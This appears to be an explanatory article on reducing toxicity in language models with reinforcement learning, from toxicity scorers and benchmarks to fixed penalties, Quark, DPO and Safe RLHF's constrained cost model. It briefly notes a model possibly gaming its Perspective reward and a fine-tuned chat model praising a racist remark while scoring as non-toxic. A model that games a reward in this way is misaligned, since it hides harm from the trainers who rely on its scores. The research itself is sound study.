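# Using safe reinforcement learning to reduce toxicity in large language models

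## What toxicity means here, and how reinforcement learning changes a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. It learns to do this in a first stage of training, called pretraining, from vast collections of web pages, books and comment threads. Some of that material is abusive, so a pretrained model will sometimes produce text that insults, threatens or demeans people. Developers then train the model further, or fine-tune it, to change which continuations it tends to produce. Reinforcement learning is one way to fine-tune. The model writes a response, a scorer grades it, and an algorithm makes well-graded responses more likely. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second grade, for harm, which must stay within a limit. Researchers first developed the idea for robots and other control problems and have recently applied it to language models.

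All of this work needs a way to score a text's toxicity numerically and a training procedure that uses those scores to change a model.

### Toxicity and harm

Toxicity here means rude, hateful, insulting or threatening language. Most researchers borrow their definition from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective API, a free online service that scores comments. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the conversation.

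That definition covers how a comment is worded and how the wording affects other people in the conversation, so "You are an idiot" is toxic even though it endangers nobody. It leaves out what might happen if somebody acted on the text. A polite, well-organised guide to burgling a house is harmful but contains no rude words. Harmlessness is broader than non-toxicity because it means the absence of all the harms that a study asks its annotators to look for, and toxicity is usually only one of them. A tool built to detect toxicity can miss many of the others. When MIT Technology Review tried an early version of Perspective, a call to gas Jews scored 29%, and adding "please" and "thank you" lowered the score to 7%.

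*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) uses "hate speech" only for attacks on people over protected characteristics such as religion or ethnicity, while toxicity covers rudeness towards anyone.

Some cases remain disputed even with this definition. Philosophers would say that a history lesson quoting a slur from a 1930s newspaper to explain it mentions the word but does not use it. Classifiers often fail to distinguish the two, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) cites earlier work that listed mentions of toxic phrases among common false positives. How much this matters depends on the text. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) examined replies that objected to hateful posts, removed the quotations, replaced the slurs with "person", and found much the same average toxicity.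 Mentions were rare in those replies, but they may well be more common in the output of a model that answers questions about history.

Readers also disagree about plainer cases. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants rated comments "not toxic" 53% of the time, slightly or moderately toxic 39% of the time, and very or extremely toxic 8% of the time. But they disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments, and a single toxicity score for each comment doesn't show that disagreement.

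### How a classifier produces a score

A toxicity classifier is a neural network that takes in a text and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes Jigsaw's version. Its first layers group the text's raw bytes into word-like units. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, turns these units into a list of numbers that represents the comment, and a final layer converts the list into a single score. Training adjusts the network so that its scores match human labels on 38 million comments, most of them in English.

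Researchers who want to run a toxicity scorer themselves often use toxic-bert, a classifier from Hanu's *Detoxify* (2020), Unitary's open-source library. It is a version of BERT, a general-purpose text encoder, trained further on Wikipedia comments from a 2018 Jigsaw competition. Up to ten annotators rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. The classifier gives each text six scores, for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity hate. Hanu warns that swearing tends to raise the toxicity score whatever the writer's intent.

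According to Jigsaw's documentation, which a user quotes in a GitHub discussion of Detoxify, a score of 0.8 for a comment such as "You are an idiot" means that eight in ten people would perceive it as toxic. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, also treat the score as a probability because Jigsaw calibrates it, rescaling the network's output to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated it on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real body of text.

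The probability that a text with a given score is toxic depends on how common toxic texts are in the collection. On a balanced dataset, a calibrated score of 0.8 means that a text is four times as likely to be toxic as harmless. If only one text in a hundred is toxic, and toxic and harmless texts each keep the same distribution of scores, the odds become 4 to 99, and the probability that a text scoring 0.8 is toxic falls to about 4%. The scores still rank the texts in the same order, but 0.8 no longer means an 80% chance of toxicity. It is therefore safer to use the score to rank texts than to read it as the share of readers who would be offended.

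Perspective also changes over time. Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers, so two papers that cite "Perspective" may have used different scorers. Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring one large benchmark at a later date reduced the number of prompts labelled toxic by 49%. Researchers will soon lose the chance to check for such differences, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service.

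### RealToxicityPrompts and its two measures

That benchmark is RealToxicityPrompts, which most experiments on toxicity in language models still use. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 English sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, drawing 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale because a random sample would have contained little abuse. They split each sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt, which averages about 12 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). About 22,000 of the prompts scored 0.5 or more on Perspective and count as toxic, while the rest look innocuous.

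To test a model, the experimenter has it write 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. The model chooses words with some randomness so that the continuations differ. Perspective scores every continuation, and the experimenter summarizes the scores with two numbers.

- **Expected maximum toxicity**: the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts.
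- **Toxicity probability**: the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 on the non-toxic prompts. These rose to 0.75 and 0.88 on the toxic prompts. GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger, did no better, with 0.52 and 0.50 on the non-toxic prompts. The problem persists in newer models that have had no safety training. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports an expected maximum toxicity of 0.48 and a toxicity probability of about 0.55 for the untreated Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

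Both measures look at the worst of many attempts, so they run far higher than the toxicity of a typical continuation. Suppose that each continuation is toxic with probability 1%, independently of the others. The chance that all 25 are clean is 0.99 multiplied by itself 25 times, and so

$$1 - 0.99^{25} \approx 0.22 .$$

If 1% of continuations were toxic, about 22% of prompts would yield at least one toxic continuation. If training halved the rate to 0.5%, that share would fall to about 12%. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large Google language model, says that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred is likely to be a serious problem for an application.

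Real models produce toxic text more often on some prompts than on others. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 4.2% of single GPT-2 continuations crossed the 0.5 threshold. If that rate held for every prompt, 66% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, well above the 48% that Gehman and colleagues measured on non-toxic prompts. The two experiments were set up differently, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is what one would expect if a minority of prompts produced much of the toxicity.

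Measured toxicity depends on the number of completions sampled as well as on the model. With no prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 generations and 0.65 over 100. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) draws only three completions per prompt in some of its tests. If each completion had a 1% chance of being toxic, three draws would flag about 3% of prompts, while 25 would flag about 22%. Labels can also mislead. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) calls an average score "toxicity probability", which is a different quantity. Readers therefore need to know the number of samples, the threshold, the scorer and the choice of prompts to interpret a reported reduction.

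### Reinforcement learning on text, step by step

Steering a model's choice of words as it writes can lower these figures without changing the model itself. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) study such methods in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes.

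Reinforcement learning treats writing as a series of decisions. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) describes this in standard terms. The state is the prompt plus every token written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over possible responses. Each chosen token is added to the text to form the next state, until the model emits a stop signal or reaches a maximum length. The model receives a reward only at the end, as a single number for the whole response.

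For detoxification, the reward can come directly from a classifier. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Large on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with a reward of 1 minus the Perspective toxicity score. Suppose the model samples two continuations of "When the driver cut her off, she shouted that he was". One ends in "a careless man" and has a toxicity score of 0.2, so its reward is 0.8, while the other ends in a slur and has a score of 0.9, so its reward is 0.1.

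To update the policy, the algorithm compares each reward with the reward expected from that starting point, perhaps 0.5 here. The difference is called the advantage. The algorithm then shifts the parameters so that every token of the first continuation (advantage 0.3) becomes somewhat more likely and every token of the second (advantage −0.4) somewhat less likely. This is crude, because the harmless words before the slur also become less likely. Over many thousands of samples, those words also appear in well-rewarded responses, so the errors tend to average out. Cao and colleagues regard the single reward at the end of each response as a main cause of slow and unstable learning, and they use a second language model to mark which words raised or lowered the reward.

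A classifier can grade toxicity, but no ready-made classifier grades helpfulness. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fills the gap with a reward model, a network trained on human preferences. Annotators see two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links their choices to an underlying score $r$:

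$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} .$$

If two responses have equal scores, the annotator is equally likely to choose either. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities. A score learned from comparisons alone therefore has no natural zero, which makes it awkward to set a limit on it.

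A policy that chases reward and nothing else can go badly wrong. If the reward is a low toxicity score, the model could collect nearly all of it by answering every prompt with the same bland sentence. Trainers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the policy $\pi$ for departing from it. The charge uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The full objective is

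$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where the averages run over prompts $x$ and, for the reward, over responses $y$ that the policy writes. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of straying. In practice, as Chaudhary and colleagues explain, the trainer subtracts a small amount at each token: $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for that token and the reference model's. If the policy gives a word probability 0.2 where the reference model gave 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the deduction is $0.1 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.07. The KL penalty protects fluency and variety. It has no view on toxicity, and if the reference model is itself abusive, the penalty pulls the policy back towards abuse.

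### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Three algorithms recur in the experiments.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) carries out the update described above while limiting the size of each step. For each sampled token, it computes the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the sample was drawn. Once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1 in the direction that raises the objective, moving it further brings no additional gain. A second network, the value function, estimates the expected reward from each state, and this estimate is used to calculate the advantage.

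Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works much like PPO but uses less memory because it has no value function. Instead, it samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the group, usually by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor a sampling loop. The optimal policy for the objective above is exactly proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so DPO expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities and substitutes that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. The result is a supervised loss on pairs of responses. Minimising this loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline.

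### What makes reinforcement learning "safe"

Nothing so far is safe reinforcement learning in the technical sense. The detoxification experiment of Cao and colleagues pursues a harmless goal, but toxicity there is simply the thing that the algorithm minimises. No level of it counts as too much, and training can end at whatever level the algorithm happens to reach. The technical sense requires a second quantity, a cost $c(x,y)$ that measures harm, and a threshold $d$ that some statistic of the cost must not exceed. With the average as the statistic, the problem becomes

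$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le d .$$

Researchers call a sequential decision problem of this form a constrained Markov decision process. Keeping helpfulness and harmlessness separate matters because they can conflict. If a single score combines them, a sufficiently helpful response can make up for an insult. With a separate limit on toxicity, a policy that exceeds the limit is unacceptable however much reward it earns. A policy within the limit gains nothing from reducing toxicity further.

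Dai and colleagues applied this scheme to language models in 2023 with Safe RLHF, which trains a separate cost model to score harm. Chaudhary and colleagues, who prefer another method, object to the resources needed to learn two models and to limiting the average harm score. "Safe" here means only that training aims to keep a chosen statistic, as measured by a particular scorer, below a set threshold, so a single response can still be toxic.

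## Toxicity as a fixed penalty in the reward

Before researchers put a limit on the harm in a language model's output, they reduced toxicity by adding a penalty for it to the reward. They set the size of the penalty before training and accepted whatever level of toxicity resulted. Most of the experiments below date from 2022 and 2023 and used GPT-2, which had no safety training.

### The formulas, and why the weight is a guess

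If toxicity is the only concern, the reward can be 1 minus the toxicity score, as in the experiment of Cao and colleagues. Writing $t(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = 1 - t(x,y).$$

If the model also has to be helpful, the trainer multiplies the toxicity score by a weight $\lambda$ and subtracts the result from the helpfulness reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, t(x,y).$$

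Both versions normally keep the KL penalty as well.

The weight $\lambda$ works as an exchange rate between helpfulness and toxicity. For example, if response A has a reward model score of 3 and a toxicity score of 0.6, while response B has scores of 2 and 0.1, then A gets the higher total reward with $\lambda = 1$ (2.4 versus 1.9). With $\lambda = 4$, B does (1.6 versus 0.6). The trainer has to decide which outcome is right, because preference scores and toxicity scores have no common unit.

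Even a trainer who knows exactly how much toxicity to accept cannot work out $\lambda$ in advance. With the penalty added, the formula for the optimal policy, on which DPO rests, becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; e^{-\lambda t(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The weight therefore sets how strongly training penalizes toxic responses, but not how often the final model produces them. If $\lambda/\beta = 2$ and all responses are equally helpful and score either 0 or 1 for toxicity, training divides the odds of a toxic response by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The toxicity rate then falls from 4% to about 0.6% on a prompt where the reference model is rarely toxic, but only from 40% to about 8% on one where it is often toxic. The overall result depends on the mix of prompts, how often helpful responses are also toxic, and how close training comes to the optimum. If the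 trained model is too toxic or too bland, the trainer has to choose another weight and start again. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights when they compared this approach with Safe RLHF.

The choice of weights changes how a model behaves. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) combined three reward models in a weighted sum for a question-answering task, one each for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. They found that the three competed with one another, and that models trained with different weights behaved differently.

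### Reinforce-Detoxify

*Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (Faal, Schmitt and Yu, 2022) uses toxicity as the whole reward, apart from the KL penalty. Its method, Reinforce-Detoxify, fine-tunes the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) with PPO on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. A classifier gives each continuation a positive reward if it is non-toxic and a negative reward if it is toxic.

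They built the classifier themselves because existing ones often flag comments as toxic merely for mentioning a group such as Muslims. They trained BERT on six tasks at once, using 1.8 million human-labelled comments published by Jigsaw. Two of the tasks were to decide whether a comment is toxic and to name the kind of toxicity. The other four were to identify any gender, religion, race or sexual orientation the comment mentions. All six tasks share one encoder, so what the network learns about identity terms can also inform its toxicity judgement. A classifier trained on toxicity alone caught 71% of toxic comments, and 83% of the comments it flagged were toxic. Training on all six tasks raised these figures to 90% and 89%. However, these results are for online comments, and a language model's output may look quite different.

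Faal and colleagues departed from textbook PPO in two ways. They used no value function and instead calculated the advantage by comparing each sampled continuation with the one the model produces when it always picks the most probable word. They also varied the KL coefficient $\beta$ to keep the policy near a target distance from the original model, though they set no such target for toxicity. The coefficient started at 0.1, rose by up to 1% per update when the policy was farther from the original model than the target, and fell when it was closer.

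Faal and colleagues tested the model on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic prompts, drawing 20 continuations for each and scoring them with Perspective. On the toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.64 to 0.17, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 70% to 4%. On the non-toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.36 to 0.12, and the share fell from 23% to 0.5%. The reward came from a different scorer, but the two are not fully independent because Jigsaw supplied both Perspective and the training data for the reward classifier.

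When Faal and colleagues then trained the model again without the KL penalty, it began to repeat itself. Given the prompt "I see a Black woman with", it wrote "a positive influence on the relationship with the relationship with the relationship" and continued in the same way. Other continuations repeated a single fragment to the end. The reward alone did not prevent this repetition because none of the text was toxic.

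### Quark

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, kept the same aim but replaced PPO's update with something closer to ordinary language-model training. Quark repeats three steps:

1. The model writes continuations, and Perspective scores them.
2. The algorithm sorts all the continuations collected so far by score and divides them into five equal groups. Each group gets its own marker, a special token placed in front of the prompt.
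3. The model trains on continuations from every group, learning to predict each one from its prompt and marker, with a KL penalty to keep it near the original.

The model thus learns what the least toxic and most toxic fifths look like. At test time, the experimenter always supplies the marker for the least toxic group. The model also generates new samples using that marker, so the least toxic group improves from round to round.

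Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 85,000 prompts and tested it on 10,000 non-toxic ones, sampling 25 continuations per prompt. Expected maximum toxicity was 0.196 and toxicity probability was 0.035, slightly lower than the 0.218 and 0.044 they obtained with PPO. Perspective supplied both the reward and the test scores, so the model could have lowered its scores partly by exploiting Perspective's quirks.

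Human raters also compared the outputs on 100 of the prompts. They judged Quark's text less toxic than the original GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons, more toxic in 7%, and neither less toxic in the other 72%. Quark's text also scored as less toxic on Perspective, but by a much larger margin. One reason for the gap is that the raters compared randomly drawn continuations, while the benchmark uses the most toxic of 25. Quark and PPO tied on these prompts, each judged less toxic in 12% of comparisons, although raters more often found Quark's text more fluent (28% to 18%). On 100 prompts from a creative-writing dataset, they judged Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 15% of comparisons and more toxic in 8%.

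Removing the KL penalty did little harm to Quark. On validation prompts, toxicity probability fell from 0.035 to 0.031, and the text became only slightly less fluent. The contrast with Reinforce-Detoxify probably comes from the training step, since Quark learns to imitate samples from all five groups and its training text therefore stays varied.

### Crediting each sentence

A single score for a whole response leaves the algorithm to work out which part was offensive. Cao and colleagues dealt with this by having a second language model mark individual words. Wu and colleagues had earlier found a simpler method, which needs only the toxicity classifier. After each sentence $s_j$, they score all the text so far and credit the sentence with the change:

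$$r_j = t(s_1,\dots,s_{j-1}) - t(s_1,\dots,s_j).$$

Suppose a three-sentence response has a toxicity score of 0.10 after its first sentence, 0.70 after the second, which contains an insult, and 0.60 after the third. If an empty text scores zero, the sentences earn rewards of −0.10, −0.60 and +0.10. The usual method would give the response a single reward of 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 at the end.

The sentence rewards add up to −0.60, which is minus the final score, because the intermediate scores cancel out. Without discounting, the two schemes therefore rank complete responses in the same order. With one final reward, PPO's value function has to learn from many examples that the second sentence caused the penalty, whereas sentence rewards penalize that sentence immediately. The third sentence earns a small bonus for diluting the insult, but the total still equals minus the final score.

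Wu and colleagues tested both schemes with PPO on GPT-2 Large, allowing up to 48 tokens per continuation and averaging over three training runs. For each prompt, they took the highest Perspective score among four continuations. These scores averaged 0.192 before PPO, 0.130 with a single reward (a 32% reduction) and 0.081 with sentence rewards (58%). They cannot be compared directly with scores from tests that draw 20 or 25 continuations.

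With sentence rewards, the model also learned more from the same number of training examples (better sample efficiency). Toxicity on held-out prompts fell much faster during training, while the text stayed almost as fluent as before. However, the classifier has to run once for each sentence instead of once for each response. A response of 48 tokens has room for only a few sentences, so the experiment doesn't show how much the method would help with long answers.

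### Chat models

Unlike GPT-2, which only continues text, chat models have already been trained to follow instructions. In *Let the Models Respond*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023) tried reinforcement learning on two chat models, RedPajama 3B and Falcon 7B (3 and 7 billion parameters). The reward came from a hate speech classifier, and the training prompts came from dialogues in which people argue against hateful remarks. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model simply to imitate the replies in those dialogues.

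They tested the models on 5,549 prompts that Perspective had scored at 0.5 or more. If the published figures are shares of toxic completions, reinforcement learning lowered the rate from 13% to 10% for RedPajama and from 10% to 8% for Falcon. Imitation did slightly better for RedPajama, at 9%, and equally well for Falcon, at 8%.

These reductions are far smaller than those for GPT-2. The chat models were less toxic to begin with, and the measure is based on single completions rather than the worst of many. The reward may also have been a poor match for the test, since a hate-speech classifier is unlikely to penalise ordinary rudeness, which Perspective scores as toxic.

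One of the published examples also shows that a reply with a low toxicity score can still praise a racist remark. Given a racist remark about Black people's looks and voices, Falcon originally replied with obscene abuse, which scored 0.88. After reinforcement learning, it described the remark's author as "responsible for this remarkable piece of prose" and added that we are all brothers and sisters. This reply scored 0.32.

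### The GPT-2 Large comparison

These experiments differ in model, prompts and number of samples, so a table comparing several methods on one benchmark is useful. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes one for GPT-2 Large. Expected maximum toxicity is 0.385 for the untrained model, 0.218 with PPO, 0.196 with Quark and 0.180 with DPO. Most of the table repeats an earlier one in *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025), which took its PPO and Quark rows from Lu and colleagues. Weng and colleagues ran DPO themselves and apparently also measured the untrained model.

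The rows below are grouped by origin. The row for the untrained model was added from Lu and colleagues' own table. Distinct pairs and triples count the different two-word and three-word sequences, divided by the length of the text, so higher values mean more variety. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Low values usually indicate fluency, but repetitive text also scores low.

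| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Distinct pairs | Distinct triples | Perplexity | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.527 | 0.520 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 11.31 | Lu and colleagues, from a 2021 paper |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 14.27 | Lu and colleagues |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 12.47 | Lu and colleagues |
| Untrained | 0.385 | 0.254 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 25.57 | Weng and colleagues |
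| DPO | 0.180 | 0.026 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 21.59 | Weng and colleagues |

The two groups report very different toxicity and perplexity for the same untrained model. Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective may explain the gap in toxicity, but not the gap in perplexity, which doesn't involve Perspective. The groups must have generated or evaluated the text differently.

Weng and colleagues treat the low perplexities of PPO (14.27) and Quark (12.47) as a likely sign of unnatural repetition, because their untrained model scored 25.57. But PPO and Quark raised perplexity by 26% and 10% from the starting value of 11.31 that Lu and colleagues report, so the text became slightly less predictable. The evidence of repetition is stronger for DPO, because one group measured the model before and after training. Perplexity fell, variety fell from 0.87 to 0.76, and the entropy of the continuations, a measure of how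 widely they spread over different possibilities, fell from 52 to 40.

The 0.254 that Yidou-Weng and colleagues report is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, though they mislabel it as an average toxicity in parts of their text.

DPO scores better than PPO on both toxicity measures in the table. But the margin in expected maximum toxicity is 0.038, and the two measurements of the untrained model differ by 0.142, so the table can't show that DPO is better. The results do suggest that DPO lowers toxicity about as well as PPO. Weng and colleagues were presenting a rival method, so they had no motive to favor DPO. They found a similar pattern on Gemma-2B, a newer Google model, where DPO cut toxicity probability from 0.23 to 0.06 and variety from 0.86 to 0.74.

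Both papers call DPO reinforcement learning, although it has no sampling loop. If low toxicity is the only goal, these results give little reason to use PPO, which is more complex. They also don't show that the model must be retrained. The rival method, TRACE, instead steers each word choice towards text that is likely to stay non-toxic. It reached 0.163 and 0.016 on the same benchmark, with variety at 0.85, and slowed generation by about 10%.

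### Rewriting is a different task

Researchers also use "detoxification" to mean rewriting a toxic sentence politely, such as changing "This idiot can't park" to "This driver can't park". In the experiments above, the model continues a prompt and has no original message to preserve, so a harmless change of subject counts as a success, but it would be a failure in rewriting. A reward for low toxicity alone would let the model ignore the input, so researchers who applied GRPO to rewriting in 2025 also rewarded preserved meaning. Results from the two tasks cannot be compared, and researchers who add a second reward term must again decide how to weigh it against the first.

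### How much toxicity, and at what price

A reward of $1 - t$ sets no threshold below which toxicity is acceptable. Lowering a score from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the reward by the same amount as lowering it from 0.92 to 0.91, though few readers would notice the first change. The algorithm keeps sacrificing other qualities for tiny gains on harmless text until the KL penalty outweighs those gains or training stops.

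The trainer also cannot tell from the result alone whether it is good enough. DPO's toxicity probability of 0.026 means that about one prompt in 38 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. If every prompt carried the same risk, about one continuation in 950 would be toxic, and a service that writes a million continuations a day would produce more than a thousand toxic ones. That may be acceptable in a tool for novelists but not in one for schoolchildren.

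A toxicity reward does not determine how much fluency and variety to give up for lower toxicity. Lu and colleagues trained one variant of Quark only on its least toxic group of samples. Toxicity probability fell from 0.035 to 0.014, but the measure of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43 and perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9. This variant does better on the toxicity reward alone, but Lu and colleagues kept the other one based on fluency and variety, which the reward does not measure.

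## Toxicity as a constraint: cost models and Safe RLHF

With a fixed penalty, the trainer chooses a weight and finds out afterwards how much harm remains. With a constraint, the trainer instead sets an acceptable level of harm, and the algorithm searches for the weight during training. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) were, to their knowledge, the first to combine this kind of safe reinforcement learning with human feedback on a language model. They measured many kinds of harm, so their results are about harmlessness in general and only partly about toxicity.

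### Writing as a constrained decision process

The formal framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, define for text. A CMDP adds one or more costs $c_j$, each with a budget $d_j$, to the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning. A policy is feasible if its expected total cost stays within every budget:

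$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_j(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d_j \quad \text{for every } j .$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can make later costs count less. The solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected total reward.

In text generation, each action adds one token, so the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state. All the randomness comes from the policy, unlike in robotics, where the same action can lead to different states if, for example, the robot slips on a wet floor.

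A robot might incur a cost at every moment that it stands too close to a person. Safe RLHF uses a simpler, single cost that is zero for every token except the last, where it is a harm score for the whole response. Without discounting, the sum above reduces to a single number $c(x,y)$, and the budget becomes the threshold $d$.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Dai and colleagues first had annotators mark each answer as safe or harmful. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The category closest to toxicity covers hate speech and offensive language, and others include discrimination, financial crime, self-harm and animal abuse. The annotators then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and ranked them twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

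Suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer, and one response refuses while the other gives well-organized advice. The advice is more helpful but also more harmful. An annotator who had to choose the better response overall would need to decide how much harm to accept in exchange for helpfulness. Each annotator would in effect apply their own value of the weight $\lambda$, and the reward model would learn some blend of these values.

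Annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. Dai and colleagues report agreement of 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% for a single overall preference. When the researchers checked a tenth of the work, they approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the overall ones. The improvement in agreement was modest, and two annotators still disagreed on roughly a third of the response pairs.

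They also trained a model with PPO on overall preferences, using the responses from their first round. The model became clearly more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Because that run lacked both the separate labels and the constraint, we can't tell from it which of them made the difference.

### The cost model

Setting a limit on a score requires a fixed point on its scale, such as zero. A score learned only from comparisons has no fixed point, so the cost model gets one from the safe and harmful labels.

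Let $y_h$ be the more harmful response in a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a response labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled safe, and let $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. For each pair, training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(c(x,y_h) - c(x,y_l)\big) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(s_h\, c(x,y_h)\big) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(s_l\, c(x,y_l)\big).$$

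The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry ranking loss, which pushes the cost of the more harmful response above that of the less harmful one. The other two terms form a classification loss, which pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

Suppose the model gives the serial-killer advice a cost of 2 and the refusal a cost of −1. The ranking term is then about 0.05 and the classification terms are 0.13 and 0.31, for a total loss of 0.49. If both costs rise by 10, to 12 and 9, the ranking term stays at 0.05. But the model now wrongly classifies the refusal as harmful by a wide margin, so the refusal's classification term rises to 9 and the total loss exceeds 9. The classification terms therefore penalize a shift that the ranking term alone would allow.

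Dai and colleagues explain the classification terms as comparisons too. They introduce a virtual response $y_0$ on the border between safe and harmful, with a cost of zero. A harmful response should rank as more harmful than $y_0$, and a safe one as less harmful. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a harmful response $y$ ranks as more harmful than $y_0$ is $\sigma(c(x,y) - 0)$, which is the expression in the classification term. Nobody has to write $y_0$, because the label already records the result of the comparison.

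The cost is therefore on a log-odds scale. A cost of 2 corresponds to roughly an 88% chance that an annotator would label the response harmful, and a cost of −3 to about 5%. These conversions are approximate because the cost model is also trained to fit the rankings.

Both the reward model and the cost model are copies of LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters, whose final layer Dai and colleagues replaced with one that outputs a single number. They trained new copies in each of three rounds, and a further "unified" pair on a balanced sample from all rounds for use in evaluation. These are the accuracies on held-out data:

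| Accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking by helpfulness | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model, ranking by harm | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model, safe or harmful | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

Ranking accuracy of about 75% may be close to the ceiling. If two annotators each rank a pair correctly 79% of the time and make errors independently, they agree on about 67% of pairs, which matches the agreement rate for safety. Even a perfect model would then match one annotator's rankings only 79% of the time.

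The cost model's classification accuracy needs to be compared with the share of responses that were safe. The ICLR version of *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of safe and harmful responses in the training pairs. In the first round, about 49% were safe, so an accuracy of 95.62% is far better than guessing. By the third round, the policy had improved and about 89% were safe. If the test data had the same mix, a rule that called every response safe would have scored about 89%, slightly more than the cost model's 85.88%. High accuracy on mostly safe data therefore doesn't show that the cost model catches the remaining harmful responses.

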